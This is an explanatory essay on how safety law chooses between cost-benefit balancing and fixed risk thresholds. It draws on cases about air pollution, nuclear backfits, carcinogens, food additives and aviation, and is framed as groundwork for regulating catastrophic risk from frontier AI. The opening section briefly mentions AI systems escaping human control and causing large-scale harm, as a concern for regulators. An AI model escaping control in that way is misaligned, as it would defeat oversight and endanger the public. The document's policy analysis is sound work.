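# Cost-Benefit Balancing and No-Harm Thresholds in Regulating Catastrophic Risk from AI

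## What separates weighing costs from setting a no-harm threshold?

Regulators can seldom remove a danger without banning its source, so a safety law needs a rule for deciding how much precaution to require. Under cost-benefit balancing, the regulator requires a precaution only if the harm it should prevent is worth more than the precaution costs. Under a no-harm threshold, the law sets a low but nonzero level of risk that counts as safe, and the regulator holds everyone to that level without weighing costs. Both rules require a cheap fix for a large danger, but they differ when safety is expensive or the danger is already small.

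Lawmakers now face this choice for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples, though newer models have since replaced them. The paper's main concerns are terrorists using a model to acquire biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that escape human control and cause large-scale harm. Such harms count as catastrophic because a single event, or a connected series of events, could kill a great many people or do damage on a similar scale, though laws and company policies set different numerical thresholds.

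### Balancing costs, and doing what an industry can

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains the balancing test on its *Mortality Risk Valuation* page. Analysts add up what people would be willing to pay for the reduction in risk, and the policy passes if that total is larger than the policy's total cost. In that case, the people who gain could in principle compensate the people who lose and still be better off. But the test does not require compensation, and its result does not depend on who gains and who loses.

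American agencies have worked under some version of a cost-benefit test for over forty years. McCabe (2026), in *EPA's new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer*, traces it to 1981, when President Reagan ordered agencies, to the extent the law allowed, not to regulate unless the potential benefits outweighed the potential costs. President Clinton's 1993 order, which is still in force, directs them to assess both and to include effects that are hard to quantify. These orders require a calculation, which is different from a rule for making the decision. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) draws this distinction in discussing EPA's decision in January 2026 to stop putting a dollar value on some of the health benefits of cleaner air. Critics accused the agency of pricing life at zero, but the change did not alter the Clean Air Act's instructions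 about what EPA may weigh when it sets a standard.

The feasibility standard lies between balancing and a no-harm threshold. It requires the strictest level of safety that an industry can achieve. The legal scholar Waisman (2016) describes this as reducing risk as far as possible without threatening the industry's existence or competitive stability. Regulators applying the standard consider whether the industry can bear the cost, but not whether the gain in safety is worth it.

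The American limit on cotton dust illustrates the difference. The dust causes byssinosis, or brown lung, and in 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had to pick a limit for yarn mills. The industry proposed 500 micrograms per cubic metre of air, at which a quarter of the workers would show at least the mildest grade of the disease. A textile union wanted 100. OSHA chose 200, which by its own estimate would still leave 13 percent of workers with some grade of byssinosis, because it judged 100 to be beyond the industry's technical capabilities. The cotton industry sued, arguing that OSHA had to show a reasonable relationship between costs and benefits. In *American Textile Mfrs. Institute, Inc. v. Donovan*, Justice Brennan (1981) rejected the argument for the US Supreme Court because the statute required protection "to the extent feasible", and feasible means "capable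 of being done". So the mills had to spend whatever they could manage, and many of their workers would still fall ill. A no-harm threshold would have required a limit that prevented those illnesses, even if mills had to close.

### "No harm" means a small risk

Waisman treats limits that apply regardless of cost or impact on industry as a separate and less common approach, which lawyers call health-based or safety-based regulation. In practice, such laws tolerate a little risk, though their wording can suggest they tolerate none. American food law lets companies use an additive only if it is safe, which the Code of Federal Regulations, in *Food Additives*, defines as a "reasonable certainty in the minds of competent scientists" that the substance is not harmful in its intended use. The definition adds that science cannot establish absolute harmlessness with complete certainty. EPA must similarly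 find a "reasonable certainty of no harm" before it sets a limit on pesticide residues in food. Turner (2011) reads the 1996 pesticide law as allowing a cancer risk of no more than one in a million.

*Why De Minimis?* (Adler 2007) explains how regulators turn "reasonable certainty" into a dose. For substances that do not cause cancer, they find the highest dose at which test animals show no adverse effect and divide it by a safety factor, typically 100, to allow for differences between animals and humans and among humans. The size of the factor is a convention, since a larger one would give more assurance and no finite one would give certainty. For carcinogens, regulators usually assume that no dose is perfectly safe, so they instead set a numerical risk threshold, often an added lifetime risk of one in a million.

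The courts have read "safe" in much the same way. In a 1980 case on benzene, a solvent that causes leukaemia, a plurality of the U.S. Supreme Court held that a safe workplace need not be risk-free, and that OSHA must find a "significant" risk before it regulates. The plurality considered a one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water plainly insignificant, but wrote that a reasonable person might well act on a one in a thousand chance of death from regularly inhaling petrol vapour.

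All of these figures are individual risks, meaning the probability that a hazard kills one person in a specified position, usually per year or per lifetime. The regulator picks that person by exposure, for example the resident who breathes the most of a factory's emissions. The figure normally includes only the risk that the hazard adds. In Adler's example, a man has a 1 percent chance of cancer without exposure to a toxin and a 1.01 percent chance with it, so the toxin imposes a risk of 1 in 10,000. Analysts of AI also need a baseline, and they use the term "marginal risk" for what a model adds to existing dangers.

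Societal risk is the probability that a single event kills at least a given number of people. For catastrophes, it can be far more informative than individual risk. An accident might have a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 and kill 100 people. If those 100 are the whole village next to the plant, each villager faces an individual risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. If the accident would instead kill 100 people at random out of a million, each person's risk is 1 in 100 million a year, which would satisfy nearly any individual limit. The societal risk is the same in both cases. The two measures can also cover different areas. Koessler and colleagues note that American nuclear regulators consider people within one mile of a plant for individual risk and within 50 miles for societal risk. A limit for AI may need no geographic boundary, since companies offer their models worldwide.

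### Ceilings and floors

A risk threshold can serve as either a ceiling or a floor. A ceiling is a level of risk that nobody may exceed, however much compliance costs. A negligible-risk floor, or de minimis level, is a level below which the regulator requires no further precautions, even cheap ones.

Both approaches can use the same numerical risk threshold. Adler describes a very short decision procedure in which the regulator permits risks below the threshold and bans those above it. In other procedures, the regulator disregards risks below the threshold and puts larger ones through a further test, which may be cost-benefit analysis. The workplace law in the benzene and cotton cases follows this second pattern. It requires regulators to reduce "significant" risks as far as feasible but sets no limit on the risk that may remain, so it could leave 13 percent of yarn workers with some degree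 of lung disease.

A two-tier standard combines a ceiling on risk with cost-benefit balancing. It excludes costs up to a required level of safety and weighs them for anything beyond it. Many industries use a ceiling together with a duty to reduce the remaining risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the gain. Practitioners call this duty ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable".

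### Pricing a small risk of death

To balance costs against deaths, a regulator needs to express both in the same unit, usually by using the value of a statistical life. In EPA's illustration, 100,000 people would each pay an average of $100 to cut their own risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million for one fewer expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* uses an average of $50 in a similar example, which gives a value of $5 million. Both figures reflect what people would pay for small reductions in risk, not the price of a particular person's life or what someone would pay to avoid certain death.

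Ten million dollars is a reasonable round figure for the value of a statistical life in the United States. EPA (2024) recommends $10.7 million in 2022 dollars, while the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated) gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The underlying evidence is less precise than these figures suggest. EPA's figure is the mean of a distribution fitted to 26 estimates, which range from $1.34 million to $30.23 million. The estimates date from 1974 to 1991, and most infer the value from the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs.

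A worker who takes a slightly riskier job for more pay is in a rather different position from a city that might lose thousands of people in a day. EPA lists "ordinary/catastrophic" among the features of a risk that affect how people perceive it, and warns that applying a value derived from one kind of risk to another may bias the result. It makes no numerical correction because it lacks the evidence for one. The standard calculation therefore counts 100 deaths in one accident as 100 times as bad as one death.

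### A worked example

Suppose that a plant has a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of an accident that would kill 100 people, and that a safety system costing $1 million a year would cut the chance to 1 in 100,000. Let *N* be the number of deaths in the accident, *p*₀ and *p*₁ its yearly probability before and after, and *V* the value of a statistical life. The yearly benefit of the system is then

*N* × (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *V* = 100 × (0.0001 − 0.00001) × $10 million = $90,000.

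The system prevents 0.009 expected deaths a year, but it costs about eleven times the value placed on preventing them. A regulator who weighs costs against benefits will therefore not require it, while one who enforces a risk ceiling of 1 in 100,000 must, because the plant's risk is ten times that limit.

The result does not depend on the exact value assigned to a life. The Department of Transportation's figure raises the benefit to $127,800, but the system would pay for itself only at about $111 million per statistical life. The size of the accident matters more. At $10 million per life, the system breaks even if the accident would kill about 1,100 people, and balancing also requires the system for any larger accident.

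In a second case, the plant already runs at a risk of one in a million a year, again with 100 lives at stake, and a measure costing $500 a year would cut the risk to one in 10 million. The measure would prevent 0.00009 expected deaths a year, worth $900. Balancing requires it because the benefit is nearly twice the cost. Under a threshold of one in 100,000, the regulator cannot require it because the plant's risk is already well below that level, though the owner may still choose to install it. Balancing can therefore be stricter than a threshold, and which rule demands more depends on the current risk and the cost of the next precaution.

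### Choosing a limit and applying it

Costs can affect a safety law when a legislature chooses the limit or when a regulator applies it. Suppose a legislature is considering a ceiling of 1 in 100,000 for plants like the one above. After weighing the $1 million cost against the $90,000 benefit, its members may choose a looser limit, or they may keep this one because they think the sudden loss of 100 people deserves more weight than the formula gives it. Once the ceiling is law, the owner of a plant with a risk of 1 in 10,000 cannot avoid it by proving that the safety system costs more than its benefits are worth.

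Brennan relied on this distinction in the cotton dust case, although the rule there was based on feasibility rather than a ceiling. He reasoned that Congress had already defined the relationship between costs and benefits when it put workers' health above every consideration except achievability. If OSHA weighed the two again, it would replace Congress's balance with its own.

A regulator that ignores costs when applying a limit can still consider them when setting it. Koessler and colleagues note that it can allow for expensive precautions, or for large benefits from the activity, by setting a less strict limit. They find that few regulators have done so through a systematic cost-benefit analysis, with shipping as an exception, and that most appear to have borrowed their limits from other industries or countries. A legislature can also restrict what the regulator considers when setting a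 limit. According to EPA, the air quality provisions of the Clean Air Act prohibit benefit-cost analysis, even though the agency has to choose the limit. Congress was still free to consider costs when it wrote those provisions.

Regulators could likewise weigh costs when setting a limit for frontier AI but not when applying it. Koessler and colleagues imagine a company that, by deploying a model, accepts a 0.01 percent increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. A regulator deciding whether 0.01 percent is too much could consider the model's benefits and the cost of better safeguards. A company whose model exceeded the limit could not cite either in its defence.

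## Where does existing law exclude costs?

Laws that exclude costs from one stage of a decision usually allow them at another. A company that cannot cite expense when the regulator sets a limit may still be able to cite it when the regulator chooses a deadline, picks a remedy or asks for something beyond the limit. Statutes differ in which stages exclude costs, and American courts have often had to infer the answer from a few words of text.

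### Air quality standards

Section 109 of the Clean Air Act requires EPA to limit the concentration of common pollutants, such as ozone and fine particles, in outdoor air. Each limit must be set at a level "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety", and EPA must review it every five years. When EPA tightened the limits for ozone and particles in 1997, trucking companies, other businesses and three states sued. They argued, among other things, that EPA should have considered the cost of the new limits.

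The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc.* (2001). Justice Scalia, writing for the Court, explained that the law requires EPA to find the highest concentration that public health can tolerate, lower it to leave a margin of safety, and set the limit there. Congress expressly told EPA to consider costs in many other sections of the Act, so Scalia would not read the same permission into such modest words as "requisite" and "adequate margin".

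The challengers also argued that a very strict limit could itself harm health, for example by closing whole industries and impoverishing the people who depend on them. Scalia called this "unquestionably true" but wrote that Congress had known it and had dealt with it elsewhere in the Act. The 1970 version let EPA waive a deadline if control equipment was unavailable and the plant's continued operation was essential to public health or welfare.

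Governments can therefore consider costs when they decide how and when to meet the limit. Each state can take expense into account when it chooses which polluters must cut their emissions. EPA can consider the feasibility of pollution controls when it sets deadlines, and can generally give an area up to ten years to comply, plus two one-year extensions. A company can use its costs to argue about who should cut emissions and how fast, but not to argue for a weaker limit.

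Scalia read "requisite" to mean neither stricter nor looser than necessary, which leaves EPA to judge how much risk is acceptable. EPA therefore does not have to set a limit of zero for ozone and fine particles, even though the rule ignores costs and neither pollutant has a known safe level. A lower court had found that EPA's reading gave the agency too much discretion because it supplied no principle for deciding how much harm was too much. The Supreme Court replied that Congress does not have to supply a precise criterion.

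Justice Breyer explained more fully why a safe level can carry some risk. He noted that people consider football equipment safe even though it carries a level of risk that would make drinking water unsafe. EPA may therefore consider how much of a given risk the public ordinarily tolerates, along with the severity of the harm, the number of people affected and the uncertainty of the estimates. It may also compare one health risk with another. Some of the parties claimed that ozone in the lower atmosphere helps prevent skin cancer and cataracts, and EPA can count any such illnesses that a stricter limit would cause, but not the cost of complying with that limit.

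Unlike Scalia, who was generally suspicious of reading costs into unclear statutes, Breyer would normally let regulators consider costs where a law is silent, because spending money where it does the most good can save more lives. But he concluded from the history of the 1970 law that Congress had excluded them here. Its sponsors wanted to force industry to invent cleaner technology, and estimates of what unknown technology will cost are speculative. One senator had warned that a required 90 percent cut in car emissions could put carmakers out of business, but the catalytic converter then made large cuts possible without that happening.

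With this much discretion, EPA might consider costs privately and describe the result as a judgement about health, as the challengers suspected it was doing. Scalia answered that proof of this would be grounds for striking down the standard, but such proof would be hard to find because the law contains no formula for an "adequate" margin.

### Nuclear power

The Atomic Energy Act sets a two-tier standard, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 1987.

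The case concerned "backfits", the changes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires at plants it has already licensed. In 1985 the NRC adopted a rule that allowed a backfit only if it would substantially increase protection and the increase justified the cost. The rule exempted changes a plant needed to meet the NRC's existing safety standard. But the NRC intended to weigh costs if it revised that standard. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a watchdog group, sued, arguing that the NRC could never consider costs when deciding on backfits.

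Neither side won outright in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. Judge Mikva's opinion for the court began with section 182 of the Atomic Energy Act, which requires "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The NRC must decide what adequate protection involves and then impose it on every plant, without considering costs at either stage. Mikva drew on a 1973 ruling in which the NRC's predecessor reasoned that the public's need for electricity does not make a plant safer.

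Adequate protection still leaves some risk, and Section 161 lets the NRC require further improvements to "minimize danger to life or property". Mikva concluded that the NRC may use cost-benefit analysis to decide when to use this power, since it does not have to use it at all. But the court struck down the 1985 rule because the rule let costs influence the definition of adequate protection.

In the earlier example, a $1 million safety system brought a benefit worth only $90,000. The NRC would have to order the system if the plant needed it for adequate protection, but the agency's own cost test would prevent the order if the plant already provided adequate protection. The $500 measure that reduced an already tiny risk would probably fail the test too, even though its benefits were worth more than its cost, because the NRC also requires a substantial increase in protection.

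Judge Williams agreed that the NRC could weigh costs above the level of adequate protection. Otherwise, if a new safety device were cheap to build into a new reactor but very expensive to add to an old one, the NRC would have to require it everywhere or nowhere. But Williams thought the court did not need to rule on considering costs below that level, since the NRC had not claimed a right to do so. He imagined a severe energy shortage in which an expensive precaution would save some lives, but the loss of nuclear power would cause an economic crisis that killed more people. An absolute ban on considering costs could then become a "suicide pact" unless Congress changed the law. The trucking companies later made a similar argument about clean air, and the Supreme Court also left that problem to Congress.

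The NRC revised its rule in 1988, and the same court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the revision in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1989). The revised rule waives the cost test when a change brings a plant into compliance with its licence or existing rules, when adequate protection requires the change, and when the NRC defines or redefines adequate protection. The 1985 rule had no exemption for redefining adequate protection. The NRC must now order any backfit that adequate protection requires, although it may consider cost when choosing between two ways to achieve it. All these provisions were still in the *Backfitting* section of the Code of Federal Regulations in July 2026.

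UCS had also asked for objective criteria to separate the changes that adequate protection requires from optional improvements. The court upheld the rule without them but left UCS free to challenge particular decisions. Whether costs count therefore depends on how the NRC classifies a change, and plant operators have good reason to contest the classification. *Backfitting Guidelines* (Allison, Conran and Trottier, 1990) describes an appeal in which an operator can argue that a change does not qualify for an exemption from cost analysis, and reports that the NRC had exempted many of its actions since 1985 on the ground that adequate protection or compliance required them.

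The NRC is rewriting many of its regulations under a 2025 executive order from President Trump. According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the NRC's July 2026 proposal would make it harder for the agency to demand design changes during construction, but would keep "reasonable assurance" as the standard for safety findings. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) does not include the backfit rule among the 17 main changes it summarises.

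A separate proposal would replace the NRC's ALARA rule ("as low as reasonably achievable") with a graded system that specifies when operators need additional controls. ALARA, which resembles ALARP, requires operators whose radiation doses are already within legal limits to reduce them further wherever they reasonably can. In Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), NRC chairman Ho Nieh compares ALARA to requiring drivers on a road with a 55-mile-an-hour limit to go as slowly as reasonably achievable. Edwin Lyman of UCS objects that companies would lose an incentive to maintain practices that protect workers and the public. The NRC considered setting a dose below which radiation counts as safe but found too little scientific support for one, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026).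 The graded system could take effect early in 2027.

### Airborne carcinogens and drinking water

Section 112 of the Clean Air Act covers more dangerous pollutants, including many carcinogens. As enacted in 1970, it required EPA to set emission limits that provided "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". One of these pollutants was vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastics. EPA estimated that plants without emission controls caused between less than one and 20 cancers a year among the 4.6 million people living around them. In 1976 it set limits at the lowest level the best available technology could achieve, which would cut emissions by 95 percent. EPA did not say whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

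The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, argued that EPA had to ban all emissions because it could not identify a safe level. EPA believed it could require only the best available technology if stricter limits would cost far more than their benefits justified. Its lawyer told the court that, on this view, if a carcinogen was known to cause harm at 100 parts per million and industry could feasibly reach only 99, EPA could set the limit at 99.

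In the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1987), Judge Bork rejected both positions. A ban on every carcinogen without a known safe level would, by EPA's account, have ended steelmaking, oil refining and electricity generation from coal and nuclear power, and Bork did not believe that Congress had intended this without discussing it. But EPA could not call a limit safe simply because industry could meet it. He divided the decision into two steps:

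1. EPA decides what level of emissions is "safe", meaning that it carries an acceptable risk. It considers only the risk to health, and if no level is acceptable, it must set the limit at zero.
2. EPA decides whether to go below the safe level to provide an "ample margin", since its estimates of risk may be wrong. Here it may consider costs and technology, and may choose the lowest feasible level.

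Bork's first step works like the lower tier in nuclear law. The second step differs because the statute requires the margin, whereas the NRC can choose whether to go beyond adequate protection. The margin matters because EPA often estimates the danger of low doses by extrapolating in a straight line from the effects of high ones. As Bork pointed out, this method necessarily shows some risk at every dose, whether or not people fall ill.

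Since Congress rewrote section 112 in 1990, EPA has started with limits based on technology. Most existing plants must at least match what the best-performing 12 percent of comparable plants already achieve, whatever the cost. EPA later reviews the remaining risk and must tighten the limit if that is needed to protect public health with an ample margin of safety. The amended law let EPA keep Bork's two-step method for this later review.

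The Safe Drinking Water Act separates health from cost by using two numbers. EPA sets a goal at which no known or anticipated harm occurs, with an adequate margin of safety. It then sets an enforceable limit as close to the goal as feasible. Since 1996, EPA has been able to set a looser limit in some cases if the benefits of the feasible limit would not justify its costs. Only the enforceable limit binds water suppliers, but the goal can affect other decisions, such as how thoroughly companies must clean up contaminated land.

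A goal based only on health can still be too strict. Chloroform forms when suppliers disinfect water with chlorine, and EPA had set its goal for chloroform at zero because it assumed that any dose might cause cancer. By 1998 EPA had concluded that small doses did not cause cancer and had proposed a goal of 300 parts per billion, but it kept zero while it awaited further advice. Judge Williams of the D.C. Circuit threw out the zero goal in *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. E.P.A* (2000) because the Act required EPA to use the best science available at the time. EPA could choose a cautious figure within the range its evidence supported, but not zero as a precaution against evidence that might appear later.

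### Food and pesticides

Congress came close to a zero-risk rule in the Delaney Clause of 1958, which forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving a food additive that causes cancer in humans or animals. It added a similar clause for colourings in 1960. Both clauses apply however small the risk. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit ruled in *Public Citizen v. Young* that the FDA could not approve a colouring with an estimated lifetime cancer risk of one in 19 billion. The judges accepted that the risk was trivial but found that the clause made no exception for negligible risks.

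The Delaney Clause still governs additives and colourings. In January 2025 the FDA relied on it to revoke approval of the dye Red No. 3, which had caused tumours in male rats. The FDA said the tumours resulted from a hormonal process specific to rats, and that the available evidence did not show the same effect in humans. Under a "reasonable certainty" standard, the FDA could have considered this difference.

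The clause used to cover some pesticide residues too. It could forbid a trace of a carcinogenic pesticide in processed food, even though EPA weighed the risks of residues on raw crops against the benefits to the food supply. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 replaced both rules with the "reasonable certainty" standard, which covers a person's total exposure to the pesticide, including through drinking water and household use. EPA must normally add a further tenfold margin of safety for infants and children.

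EPA can still consider benefits under a narrow exception for some existing pesticide residues that may cause cancer. It can allow a higher risk if the pesticide protects consumers from a greater danger to health, or if losing it would significantly disrupt the food supply. Even then, the yearly risk cannot exceed ten times what the ordinary standard permits, and the lifetime risk cannot exceed twice what it permits.

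An older law, the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act, still requires EPA to balance costs and benefits when it decides whether a company may sell a pesticide. EPA must determine whether the product poses an unreasonable risk, "taking into account the economic, social, and environmental costs and benefits" of its use. Since 1996 this test has also incorporated the no-harm standard for residues in food. EPA may therefore accept some danger to farmworkers or wildlife because a pesticide is valuable to farmers, but it ordinarily cannot accept an unsafe residue in food for that reason.

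### Toxic chemicals and medical devices

The law on industrial chemicals moved away from balancing more recently. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 also targeted "unreasonable" risks, and EPA had to weigh a chemical's dangers against its benefits and the economic effects of regulation. It then had to choose the least burdensome measure that would give adequate protection. In 1991 a federal appeals court struck down most of EPA's ban on asbestos, largely because EPA had not properly shown that less burdensome measures would fail.

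Congress amended the law in 2016, and EPA must now decide whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". It must also consider people who are especially exposed or vulnerable. This gives "unreasonable" an unusual meaning, since people generally judge whether a risk is reasonable partly by what they gain from taking it. EPA instead considers factors such as the severity of the harm, the number of people exposed and the quality of the evidence.

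If EPA finds that a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, it must regulate the chemical enough to remove that risk, but it considers costs and benefits when choosing among bans, restrictions, warnings and other measures. The law allows temporary exemptions, for example for a critical use with no feasible safer alternative, or where compliance would seriously disrupt the economy or national security. Similarly, under the air quality law, costs influence the means and timing of compliance but not the goal.

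The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, directly requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", first through safer design, then protective measures such as alarms, and finally warnings and training. It defines the phrase to mean as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". A manufacturer therefore need not remove a hazard if doing so would make the device worse for patients overall. For example, it need not use a thinner needle if that needle could not deliver the drug.

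The device's remaining risks must also be acceptable when weighed against its benefits to the patient. This test balances health risks against health benefits. The definition contains no exception for a precaution that is merely expensive. Under the previous law, the 2012 European edition of the industry's risk-management standard stated that manufacturers could not use ALARP to stop reducing risk for economic reasons. "As far as possible" still has practical limits, because the regulation's standard for safety is the generally acknowledged state of the art. The regulation sets no numerical limit, so manufacturers and the private bodies that certify higher-risk devices have to judge when further reduction is no longer possible.

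### The burden of proof in the workplace

Excluding costs does little for safety if the regulator cannot prove enough danger to act. OSHA, for example, cut the workplace limit for benzene from 10 parts per million to 1, under a policy of reducing exposure to any carcinogen to the lowest feasible level. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down the new limit because OSHA had not first shown that workers faced a significant risk under the old one.

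A nuclear operator cannot obtain a licence until the NRC finds that its plant provides adequate protection, so doubts about safety can keep the plant closed. In the workplace, the same doubts can keep a stricter limit from taking effect, because employers can continue under the existing limit until OSHA shows a significant risk. The benzene plurality did not demand scientific certainty and let OSHA make cautious assumptions that reputable scientific opinion supported. But OSHA must still justify each new limit, and even then the limit must be feasible.

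Justice Rehnquist, who cast a fifth vote against the benzene limit, thought that Congress had unconstitutionally left OSHA to make the basic choice between lives and costs. Scalia noted in the U.S. Supreme Court's clean air decision that Rehnquist would have upheld the workplace law if it had excluded costs altogether. On that view, a ban on considering costs limits the regulator's power as well as industry's defences, because elected legislators have already made the choice.

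The table compares these laws and gives their current status or a recent example of their use.

| Law | What the regulator must decide | Where costs are excluded | Where costs or benefits return | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, section 109 | What air quality protects health with an adequate margin | Setting the limit | State plans and deadlines | In force; EPA's January 2026 change to its cost-benefit methods left it intact |
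| Atomic Energy Act | What provides adequate protection | Defining and enforcing that level | Improvements beyond it | In force; backfit rule current in July 2026 |
| Clean Air Act, section 112 | What emissions are safe, then what margin is ample | Deciding what is safe | Setting the margin | Amended in 1990; two-step method remains for later reviews |
| Safe Drinking Water Act | What level causes no known or anticipated harm | Setting the health goal | Setting the enforceable limit | In force; EPA used it in 2024 to limit "forever chemicals" (PFAS) |
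| Delaney Clause | Whether an additive causes cancer in humans or animals | Throughout | Nowhere | In force for additives and colourings; FDA applied it in 2025 |
| Food Quality Protection Act | Whether residues meet "reasonable certainty" of no harm | Ordinary residue limits | Narrow exception with its own ceiling | In force since 1996 |
| Toxic Substances Control Act | Whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk | Judging the risk | Choosing the remedy; temporary exemptions | 2016 version replaced the balancing test; EPA used it in 2024 to ban the main remaining form of asbestos |
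| EU Medical Device Regulation | Whether the maker has reduced risk as far as possible | No exception for expense | Benefits to patients count | Has applied since May 2021 |
| Occupational Safety and Health Act | Whether a significant risk exists | Judging significance | Feasibility limits the remedy | In force since 1971 |
| Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act | Whether a pesticide's risks are unreasonable given its benefits | Ordinary limits on residues in food | Most other risks | In force, with the 1996 residue standard added |

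## How are the numerical limits chosen?

Safety statutes mostly use words such as "safe" or "ample margin" and leave the number to an agency. Rosenthal, Gray and Graham (1992), in *Legislating Acceptable Cancer Risk from Exposure to Toxic Chemicals*, found no American guideline that fixed a universally acceptable level of risk. In 1989 the main House and Senate clean air bills would have set numerical limits on the risk from toxic emissions, but the law that passed in 1990 kept a number only as a trigger for further review. Officials therefore chose most of the limits in use today, and the reasons they gave vary a good deal in quality.

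### One in a million

The best-known limit came from regulating diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that farmers gave cattle to speed growth and that can cause cancer. A 1962 amendment to the Delaney Clause let the FDA approve such drugs for livestock if inspectors found "no residue" in the meat. But chemists kept finding smaller traces as their methods improved, so the FDA had to decide how sensitive a test needed to be, and therefore how much residue mattered.

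Mantel and Bryan (1961), two scientists at the National Cancer Institute, argued in *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents* that nobody can identify a safe dose of a carcinogen without first naming a permissible risk, however small. They used 1 in 100 million as an example and acknowledged that any definition of "virtual safety" was arbitrary. No animal experiment is large enough to measure such a risk directly, so they extrapolated from the effects of higher doses.

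A simplified calculation shows how much the permitted dose depends on the target risk. Suppose a drug gives tumours to an extra 10 percent of test animals at a daily dose of 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and that risk rises in proportion to dose. A target of 1 in a million is 100,000 times smaller than 10 percent, so the permitted dose is 100,000 times smaller than the tested one, or 0.0001 milligrams per kilogram. With the same evidence but a target of 1 in 100 million, the permitted dose falls to 0.000001 milligrams per kilogram.

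The FDA proposed an acceptable cancer risk of 1 in 100 million in 1973 and changed it to 1 in a million in 1977. *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979* collects extracts from the official notices that give its reasons. Many commenters had called the first figure unnecessarily conservative, and the agency's head concluded that it was too restrictive for the small gain in public health. In 1979 the FDA said the acceptable risk should be as high as possible without significantly increasing human cancer, so that companies could use carcinogenic animal drugs and additives. Outsiders had suggested figures from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100 million. The agency found it hard to choose between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, and took the more cautious figure.

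Rodricks (2019), who was an FDA scientist at the time, credits the new figure to the agency's chief lawyer, Peter Barton Hutt. *The origin of the 10⁻⁶ "one in a million" acceptable cancer risk* quotes passages of this memoir in which Hutt pairs the figure with the proportional model used above. By then several scientists had shown that Mantel and Bryan's curve could underestimate the risk at low doses. The number means little without the model used with it, because a looser target may permit less of a drug than a strict one if its model gives higher estimates of risk.

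The FDA issued its final rule in 1987 after conceding, according to a later FDA proposal, that it could never be sure no trace of a drug would remain in food. The regulation treats a residue as adding no significant cancer risk if its concentration corresponds to a lifetime risk of 1 in a million in the test animals (FDA, 2018).

This risk is very small for one person, averaging 1 in 70 million a year over 70 years. If 330 million Americans faced it, about five of them would develop cancer from it each year. In 1977 the FDA compared its limit, which is a lifetime risk, with the average yearly risk of dying on the road, about 1 in 4,000. Over 70 years the road risk is roughly 1 in 57, so the FDA understated how much smaller its limit was.

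### Two numbers for benzene

EPA had to choose a number after Judge Bork ruled in 1987 that it must decide which emissions of an airborne carcinogen are safe before it considers costs. It started with benzene, and in 1988 it asked for comments on four ways to define acceptable risk: judge each industry separately, limit the total number of cancers, limit the most exposed person's risk to 1 in 10,000, or limit that risk to 1 in a million.

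The 1989 benzene rule combined parts of all four. EPA presumes that a lifetime cancer risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 is acceptable for the most exposed person. It then sets the "ample margin of safety", where it tries to bring the risk for as many people as possible to 1 in a million or below.

The most exposed person in this calculation breathes the highest concentration near the plant for 70 years. Few real people do, which is one reason EPA could accept a higher risk for that person than for a whole city. Bork had suggested looking at the risks of everyday activities such as driving, and EPA surveyed such risks before choosing its limit. Everyday risks differ by factors of many thousands, so EPA could not derive a single limit from them. It therefore treats 1 in 10,000 as a presumptive limit, and also considers how many cancers it expects in the surrounding population and how uncertain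 the estimates are.

### Accident rates in aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight

Aviation regulators could start from accident records. Koessler and colleagues cite 1988 guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), under which a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. European guidance on the equivalent requirement explains the arithmetic:

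1. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes.
2. Failures in the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse.
3. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures that could each be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share of the total.

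The calculation is 1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100, which gives one in a billion. The figure of 100 is arbitrary, according to the European guidance, but dividing the limit lets the team designing one system check that system's share. Nobody can check a limit for the whole aircraft until engineers have analysed every system. However, if an aircraft's systems could fail catastrophically in 300 ways and each only just meets the limit, they could cause three times as many accidents as the regulators intended. Regulators also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the designers think that failure is.

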